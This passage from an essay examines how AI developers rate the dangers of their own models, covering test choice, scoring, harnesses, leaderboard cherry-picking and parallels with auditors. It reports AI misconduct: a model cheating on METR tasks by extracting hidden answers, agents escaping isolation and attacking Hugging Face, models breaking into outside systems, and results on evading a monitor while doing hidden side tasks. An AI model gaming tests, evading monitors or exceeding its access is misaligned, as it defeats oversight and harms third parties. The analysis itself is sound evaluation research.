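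The rating also depends on how the developer words the threshold. A model crosses CB-2 only if it can replace a rare specialist across the whole job, from designing an agent through testing and formulating it to spreading it. If replacing the specialist at the design stage were enough, more models would cross. The wording matters even more for automated AI research, where one way to cross the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. When it surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, they estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold on average, but Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. Both estimates can be true, since a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.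 An assessor who measured acceleration by individual productivity would have concluded that the model crossed the threshold.

The developer then picks its tests. Mougan and colleagues compare three that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so it is cheap to run and fairly easy. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym covers the most flaws, requires the model to do the whole task, and appears to cost the most. A developer could choose any of them in good faith. Failure on the easy test is reassuring, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find and exploit one on its own, but success proves little. Running only hard tests will lower the scores a developer reports, while running only easy tests lets it dismiss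 high scores on the grounds that the tests were easy.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low because it declines to help, so Anthropic's red teams (people who try to plan an attack with the model) generally used an earlier version without those refusals. Even that version occasionally refused or held back.

The time and computing budget a developer gives the model can affect the rating too. In one test, the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform and designs better ones. Anthropic gave it two hours and a million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. In a second version, the model got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of another model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The second version is closer to how a patient attacker would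 work. Less effort in testing usually leads to a lower score and a lower risk rating, so a developer that stops early errs in its own favor.

Developers have more choice in how they score a test than it seems. Mythos 5.1 tried the RNA test eight times. Anthropic compares the model's average attempt with the results of 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field, and on average the model predicted sequences better than 90% of them. One of the eight attempts beat the best human. An attacker who could run the model eight times and recognise the best result could match that performance, so scoring by the best attempt would push the rating up.

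Three chemistry experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median was 3 and the average 2, and a different third expert could have raised the average by a whole point. Anthropic stressed that no expert had given a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

Updating a test can also change results. When Anthropic revised a virology quiz to suit newer models, the ranking of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful, and is probably right, but if the risk threshold had been 0.57, the revision would have changed which model exceeded it.

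### From the score to the danger

A developer's largest judgment is how much danger the scores indicate. Anthropic repeated its crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two teams with a plant-disease specialist and three with general microbiologists. The specialist teams did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise for this scenario, a result close to what CB-2 describes.

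Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because of four weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies, and gave confident technical estimates that turned out to be guesses. These weaknesses count seriously against a higher rating because people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, and a CB-2 model is supposed to make such expertise unnecessary. But Anthropic gives no rule for how bad the weaknesses must be to keep a model below the threshold, and it suspects that they are somewhat less severe in the released version than in the one the red teams used. Another assessor could have given the crop exercise more weight and reached the opposite finding.

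Anthropic also treats high scores on its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to cross the threshold. Similarly, in a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test now seems too easy and uses simulated people as targets. But the simulated targets were already a limitation before anyone ran the test. A high score should count as a warning if a low one would have counted as reassurance, at least until there is a better test.

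The developer then gives itself credit for safeguards. For known weapons, the CB-1 category, Anthropic assumes that the dangerous ability is present and relies on filters, access controls and security to make the risk "low, but still not negligible". That credit is justified only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in this protection. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months and that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though no higher than "low". In the ratings it published during the gap, Anthropic had taken credit for filters that some traffic never passed through. An assessor who allowed for undiscovered failures of this kind would rate the risk higher from the start.

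### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

Finally, the developer states the result, usually in a word or two. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would misuse their access to sabotage work or manipulate decisions as "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview, it called the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) very low but higher than for previous models. In June it also rated this risk very low for Claude Sonnet 5, but again higher than for that model's predecessors. The label can therefore stay the same while the risk rises repeatedly. Readers may also interpret it differently, with one taking "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

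In August Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though its arguments probably still supported "very low". By its own account, then, it could have defended either rating. Choosing the higher one is to its credit, but a less careful company could have kept "very low" on the same evidence. Anthropic has also published the wrong rating by mistake. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave the misalignment risk as "low" for sixteen days before Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

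Developers also write that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. This can be true of a model that almost certainly has not crossed it as well as one that probably has, so the rating depends on how the developer resolves the doubt. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 abilities, and treats the model as if it does. It is also uncertain about CB-2 abilities, but treats the model as if it lacks them. If it had handled CB-2 the way it handled CB-1, Mythos 5.1 would have counted as over the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's doubt about CB-2 may be smaller, but it gives no probability for either, so outsiders cannot compare them. It applied its expanded biology safeguards anyway, which reduced the practical effect of treating the two differently.

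### Two results that depend on the method

Ratings in words make it hard to measure how far apart two honest assessors could be. Two capability tests give an idea in numbers.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same software. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

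| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A strong model, but not a record |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Nearly two working weeks, with almost no upper limit |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts | Nearly seven working weeks, a huge leap |

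Each figure has an honest rationale. METR normally counts cheating as failure because the model did not do the assigned task. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the attempts as successes measures what the model achieved by any means, but a model that stole an answer may not have been able to work it out. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval for that estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

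The choice between them should depend on what the assessment is for. A laboratory that wants to automate research has no use for a stolen answer, so it makes sense to score one as a failure. But for someone worried about hacking, getting at the hidden answer is part of the ability being assessed.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that estimate might conclude that progress had stalled, while one who saw only the estimate of 270 hours might conclude that OpenAI had automated most of an engineer's job. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best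 existing models.

The other case involves the test software, or harness, which passes tasks to a model and carries information from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's own account of the test, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. The Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

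ARC Prize considers both results valid because the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with its maker's own tools. A reader who saw only the 62.7% score would think that people, who can solve every game, still have a clear advantage, and one who saw only the 99.9% score would think the test had nothing left to measure.

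OpenAI cites a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including The Next Web itself, then compared this figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so they should have compared 99.9% with 62.7% instead. OpenAI had pointed out this problem earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), when GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that looked weak.

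Tests of dangerous capabilities require the same choice of software as ARC-AGI-3, which does not itself measure danger. A developer benefits from using the generous harness when it advertises a model and the plain one when it checks whether the model can help build a weapon. An outsider can ask whether the company used the same settings for both.

### Models that grade other models

Developers also use AI models as raters. In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it cannot replace them.

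The answer key limits how much a biased grader can distort the result. If a Claude grader scored another Claude model too generously, the model would look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Overstating the danger is the safer mistake. In a test of honesty or obedience, the same leniency would make the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic uses Claude as a monitor as well as a grader. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task while a second model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, which suggests that it is better at deception. Anthropic partly discounted this result because it had since switched to a stronger monitor, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had succeeded unnoticed 15% of the time against the older monitor, while Mythos 5.1 did so against the newer one 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and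 13.9% with it on. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at evading current oversight. That is a fair assessment of the risk today, but it depends on one Claude model continuing to catch another.

The main reason to use AI raters is that they can read more records than people can. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agents found three break-ins into outside systems, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, and found in them a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That break-in happened in January 2026, the month before Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

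Human spot checks would help show whether a rater is careless in general, but they are poor at finding the single event that would change a rating. If people read 500 transcripts drawn at random from 141,000 and find no break-in, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the transcripts contain one, which could still be around 850 transcripts.

### What could play the part of dealer quotes

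An AI catastrophe has no market price and almost no loss history, so outside ratings would have to replace dealer quotes. Ideally, several assessors would rate the same evidence without knowing the developer's rating or one another's.

METR has provided something close to an outside estimate of these risks. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim in February that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR saw unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. By August, Anthropic was calling this risk "low" and expressing less confidence. METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and found it strong at tasks with a clear numerical goal but below expert level at tasks that require research judgment. It thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier projects lasting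 several weeks, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding. The two assessments are less independent than two separate estimates would be, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with a staff member.

Trend lines can partly substitute for market data. Anthropic combines many test results into a capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 162 (with a 95% interval of 158 to 169) and Opus 5 scores 161. A developer that rated two such similar models very differently would need to explain why. But Anthropic calculates this version of the index from its own internal results, so it is closer to a bank's in-house model than to a published price. Outsiders could instead use the index it is based on, which is published by Epoch AI, a research group.

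Both substitutes are weaker than a firm quote in one respect, because a dealer who quotes a bad price may have to trade at it, while an outside assessor who underestimates a risk usually loses only reputation.

### What a reasonable procedure could still require

When nobody can say what the right rating is, outsiders can still ask how the developer arrived at it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find little stable scientific consensus about managing these risks. They do describe an order of work that established standards share, in which an organisation decides how it will judge a risk before it analyses it. A developer could follow that order and commit to the following:

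- Before testing the final model, write down the tests, the scoring rules and the results that would put the model over the threshold. Anthropic does part of this. It marks an RNA result as notable if the average attempt beats 75% of the human participants, for example, but it gives no such mark for the crop-disease exercise, which bore more directly on CB-2.
- Report every run, including failures and abandoned tests. In its charts of the RNA results, Anthropic left out runs that did worse than the median human. This makes the model look more capable, so it hardly suggests concealment, but readers cannot see how erratic the model was.
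- State the uncertainty as a number. For a threshold, that means a probability that the model has crossed it.
- If a reasonable change in scoring would alter the conclusion, publish both results, as METR did.
- Try as hard to get a high score in danger tests as in the tests used for advertising.
- Give a dated reason for each departure from the plan. Anthropic explained, for instance, that it intends to retire a test of evading DNA screening because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory.

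None of this requires agreement about how dangerous the AI model is, and a court or an auditor could check most of it from records. An English judge does something similar when asking whether a determining party considered the dealer quotes before turning to its own valuation model.

The main objection to fixed procedures is that they go out of date quickly. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had become too capable for the tests to measure. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that had committed to last year's tests might now learn nothing from them, or might trigger expensive safeguards because of a result that is no longer very informative.

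This is a strong argument against fixing tests for years, but a developer could write a new plan for each model, a few weeks before the final tests. Medical researchers similarly have a separate plan for each trial, and leading medical journals have required them since 2005 to register the trial before they enrol patients. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did.

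A developer that cannot choose its tests in advance can also decide in advance when it will move to harder ones. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that take few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, point to a higher risk or reach the top of the scale. Under such a rule, after the inconclusive influence-campaign test, Anthropic would have had to run a better test or assume the worst in its rating until it had one.

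Developers should still be able to run unplanned tests, which may reveal dangers nobody expected, as long as they label them as unplanned. The harder problem is that a developer could write a plan with easy tests and follow it perfectly. If the developer had to file the plan with an outside assessor before testing, the assessor could object while the plan could still be changed and before anyone knew the results.

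## What developers report and what they leave out

Outsiders seldom see a developer's test plan, so they mostly judge the developer by what it publishes. Researchers have measured how much developers publish. In a few cases, someone has also repeated a developer's test or later discovered what a company left out.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest count of what developers disclose, covering 13 companies. It gives each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information the company has made public about its main model. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote reports for the index. The researchers compiled the public record for the other six, including Anthropic. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89% of the items. The companies could then object or publish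 more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 40.7 points, down from 58 in 2024, but the fall is a poor measure of how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. Some companies new to the index, such as xAI with 14 points, disclose very little. In 2024 every company had written its own report, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Individual cases show a retreat more clearly. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025.

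The items on testing bear most directly on self-assessment.

| What the company published about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests run before release | 4 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Results showing how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the tests | 0 |

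Twelve companies report capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) report risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, which is that capability results help sell a model while risk results can help someone who sues. A high disclosure score does not make a company a better judge of danger. IBM got 95 points, the most in the index's history, for a fairly small model that had much less danger to report.

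Some companies disclose more when asked. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. After the index asked, some companies described their measures for the first time, and 8 of the 13 now describe them. Those companies may not have disclosed their measures earlier only because nobody had pressed them.

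The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the quality of safety work as well as its disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. For risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed.

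These grades are the opinions of experts who chose their own weights, and the institute published only the averages. Its separate information-sharing category gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The risk-assessment category gives no such credit, but experts who read about a company's tests can judge only how many dangers the tests cover, not how closely anyone watches the models while the tests run. OpenAI ranked first in that category for its broad tests and use of outside testers. Less than six weeks after the cutoff for the experts' evidence, its agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

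Outsiders seem to report on social harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and pollution, in much more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

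That comparison makes developers look worse than it should. The researchers scored each developer's report on all seven topics, but they found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was scored on bias and didn't get a zero for leaving out pollution. Most of the zeros therefore probably went to developers.

The trend over time is better evidence. Developers' reporting on environmental impact scored an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The mix of companies changed over that period, but some companies also reported less. Meta evidently knew how to report its tests for bias, since it described them in detail for the first two generations of its Llama models, but it described them only vaguely for its most recent release.

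Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at commercial and nonprofit developers. One said that such tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies keep quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. But some also complained that good tests for these harms don't exist, which would make silence more excusable. The study left out weapons and hacking, so its scores don't apply to catastrophic risk, though the motives the interviewees described might.

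### Whether the results support the safety claims

A published score supports a claim of safety only if readers know what score would have counted as dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, examined reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He concluded that models often seemed to perform well on biology and hacking tests, and that the companies usually failed to explain why a model with such results was still safe. This is one critic's reading, and the models he discussed are now old.

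Outside reviews of newer claims have been mixed. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim about automated research, while the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with the company's finding on chemical and biological weapons.

Readers also need to know whether the model saw the test questions during training, which would raise its score. A raised score on a test of dangerous knowledge overstates the risk, which is the safer error, but on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests it makes the model look safer than it is. No company in the transparency index disclosed enough for outsiders to correct for this.

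A developer that admits its model has a dangerous ability, but considers the risk low because of its filters, should show how often people get past them. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published any results on how well their safeguards work. Even good results would not have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because they cover only filters that are switched on.

### Choosing which result to publish

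A developer can mislead people with accurate results by running a test many times and publishing only the best one. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operator converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating each competitor's strength from which others it beats. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

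In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions in the ranking. Google had 10 in the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

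Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. Suppose N copies of a model all deserve a score of s, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. If the luck follows a bell curve, the best of the N scores will on average be

s + c × σ,

where c is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

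Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two copies of one model without telling the operator they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so chance could easily have produced the difference. With that much random variation, a company that picked the higher-scoring of two copies would gain about 6 points on average, and one that picked the highest-scoring of 27 would gain about 22.

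Real versions differ in quality too, so a company can gain more by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. How much Meta gained is unknown, because Singh and colleagues could not see its private versions' scores. Their simulations don't settle the question, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

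Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the same ranking, and they acknowledge this. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, disputed several of their claims, replying that all developers may test several versions and that the bias from choosing the best disappears quickly as users cast new votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The Decoder reports that Arena also denied that submitting several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage. The software developer Simon Willison found an earlier version of this defense disappointing, because developers could still publish the best-scoring version and quietly withdraw the rest.

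New votes correct for luck, so a copy that scored well by chance will fall back to its true score. They do not help if Arena's voters really prefer a version that is no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues showed how this can happen by training models on different amounts of Arena conversation. A model trained on none won 23.5% of its contests on a closely related test, while a model whose training mixture was 70% Arena conversations won 49.9%. The extra training did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

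Llama 4 Maverick seems to have been such a case. A version that Meta had adapted for conversation reached second place in April 2025. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta had released to the public then came 32nd. By September the leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, had a policy of listing only generally available models.

A developer could use the same method to lower a danger score. Suppose it has ten candidate versions of a model and releases the one that scores lowest on a weapons test. That version is probably a little safer than the others, but chance probably also lowered its score, so it is likely more dangerous than the score suggests. The developer could correct for this by retesting the chosen version with new questions.

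### Developers' scores and independent re-runs

When someone else runs a developer's test, the score often changes, and it can be hard to tell why. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Epoch AI, which created the test, ran it on the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and found that the model solved about 10%.

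Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better test software, given the model more computing time, or used a different set of problems (180 instead of Epoch's 290). ARC Prize said the released model was smaller than the version of o3 it had tested in December. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch's. So the headline score was probably accurate for the model and settings OpenAI used, but it gave customers the wrong idea of what they would get.

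An older case shows how much the test set-up alone can change a score. In 2023 Meta reported that its LLaMA 65B model had scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face gave the same model 48.8% in a public ranking. When Hugging Face repeated the exam with two other testing programs, the model scored 63.6% and 63.7%.

The questions were the same, but the programs scored the model's answers differently. The program behind the low score compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer, while the original one compared only those for the letters A to D. This difference explained the whole gap of almost 15 points. Anyone who trusted the first independent figure would have wrongly concluded that Meta had exaggerated.

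Sometimes the figures match. ARC Prize itself measured the 99.9% that OpenAI advertises for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

A few cases can't establish how large the gap usually is, and these come from tests on which a developer wants a high score. On a danger test, an independent score well above the developer's would be worrying, but outsiders can rarely check for one. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM had published a risk test that others could repeat.

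### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

A developer can report a failure only if it knows about it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to California's later suit, OpenAI had told the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such sessions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

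Accounts differ about who noticed first. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI on August 3 that the company had been unaware of the escape until Hugging Face detected the attack and told the FBI. They relied on press reports and were threatening OpenAI with legal action. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity too.

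The dates favor Hugging Face. OpenAI may have noticed something odd during the attack, but it identified its own agents four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitoring may have been weak for some time. The Iowa Attorney General's letter repeats press reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. If those reports are right, OpenAI could have given a sincere but inaccurate description of its oversight.

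On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attorneys general and many others had written that the aim was to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face could discover the break-in by itself, but explaining what the agents were doing required evidence from OpenAI.

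### Bad news that developers reported themselves

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time. Anthropic found them by going through its records after OpenAI's announcement.

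This is the strongest example of a voluntary report, because Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, even under SB 53's reporting rules. But it looked for the break-ins only after a competitor's failure showed they were possible, and its first search missed a fourth. Its decision to publish is evidence of honesty, but the months of delay are a reason to doubt its monitoring and the risk ratings it published in the meantime.

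Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is fair for Anthropic but overstated for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Their broader point still holds, because a less watchful victim might never have noticed the break-in. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, and both writers support a bill in Congress that would license outside bodies to do it.

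OpenAI also gave one of its models a rating it had reasons to avoid. On September 1, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It therefore limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

OpenAI, not a regulator, made that rating, but the company was under heavy pressure. On August 7, less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face and four days after the letter from the attorneys general, it first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. A low rating would have been hard to defend by then. The high rating also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. The company began releasing the model two days after announcing the rating, and it was advertising Astra as the best available at cybersecurity, so the rating may even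 have impressed some customers.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive, because OpenAI gave up or postponed the income from a new flagship model. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The public learned of this from a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed on September 28, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results than that it publishes them. The timing again suggests pressure, since an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models.

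Nobody can calculate what share of their bad results developers report, because the number of unreported results is unknown. Some unreported results have come to light once, when OpenAI admitted more losses of control to California's Attorney General than it had disclosed to the public.

### Omission, inconsistency and dishonesty

This evidence is useful for detecting omissions and inconsistencies, because anyone can check whether a company published a risk test or whether two groups got different scores for the same model. It is of very little use for detecting dishonesty, because an honest company and a dishonest one can leave the same public record. For example, the transparency index gives a zero both to a company that never ran a test and to one that hid the result.

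The interviews by Reuel and colleagues come closest to evidence of intent, since one person said outright that companies leave out figures that would embarrass them. But a company that doesn't report its emissions has not lied about them. The re-runs don't reveal a lie either, because although OpenAI chose the flattering number for o3, it had also published the lower one.

AI developers have also produced too few ratings for the kind of comparison that exposed the banks' bias. To show that a developer published a rating it did not believe, an investigator would need the records its staff made while deciding on it, such as earlier drafts, objections from colleagues and discarded test runs. Outsiders rarely get those records without a subpoena or the company's permission.

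## What auditors and rating agencies show about judges paid by those they judge

An outside assessor could examine internal records that readers of a developer's risk assessments never see, but the developer will often hire that assessor. Companies have long hired their own financial auditors, and since the 1970s most bond issuers have paid for their own credit ratings. Economists call it issuer-pays when the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. They have studied how this arrangement distorts judgments in both professions, and they tested an alternative in one Indian state.

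### Checking a statement and predicting an outcome

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and a financial auditor checks them against written accounting rules. The auditor examines contracts, bank records and samples of transactions, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under those rules. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not certainty, that the accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to mislead investors. A second auditor with the same records could redo the work. Auditors mostly don't assess a company's future, though they must warn readers if they seriously doubt that it will survive the next year.

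A credit rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, predicts how likely a borrower is to repay and expresses this as a grade, with AAA the highest. Some highly rated borrowers will default even if the agency does its job well, so only its record over many borrowers can show whether its grades are too generous. Agencies also take the borrower's figures largely on trust. Herpfer and Maturana (2025) explain in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that agencies work from what firms report and conduct no audits of their own. They can rely on reported figures partly because an auditor has usually checked the accounts already.

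An AI risk assessment contains claims of both kinds. An auditor could check from records whether the developer ran the tests it describes, reported every run and kept its filters switched on. An audit might have caught Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biology filters. An auditor could also check whether the developer followed its safety framework, but the developer wrote that framework, so it is a weaker standard than accounting rules, which companies don't write for themselves.

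The judgment about whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached the CB-2 threshold is harder to classify, but it resembles an estimate in a company's accounts, such as the money Assured set aside for future claims, which PwC audited. An auditor can test the method and assumptions behind such an estimate but cannot confirm the number. A statement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" is a prediction, like a credit rating, but there are far fewer outcomes to compare it with. Anyone who makes that prediction from a system card also relies on mostly unaudited figures.

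### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on audits comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their auditors.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the factory hired and paid the auditor, and the regulator hardly looked at the reports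 because it did not believe them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years and had four parts:

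- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
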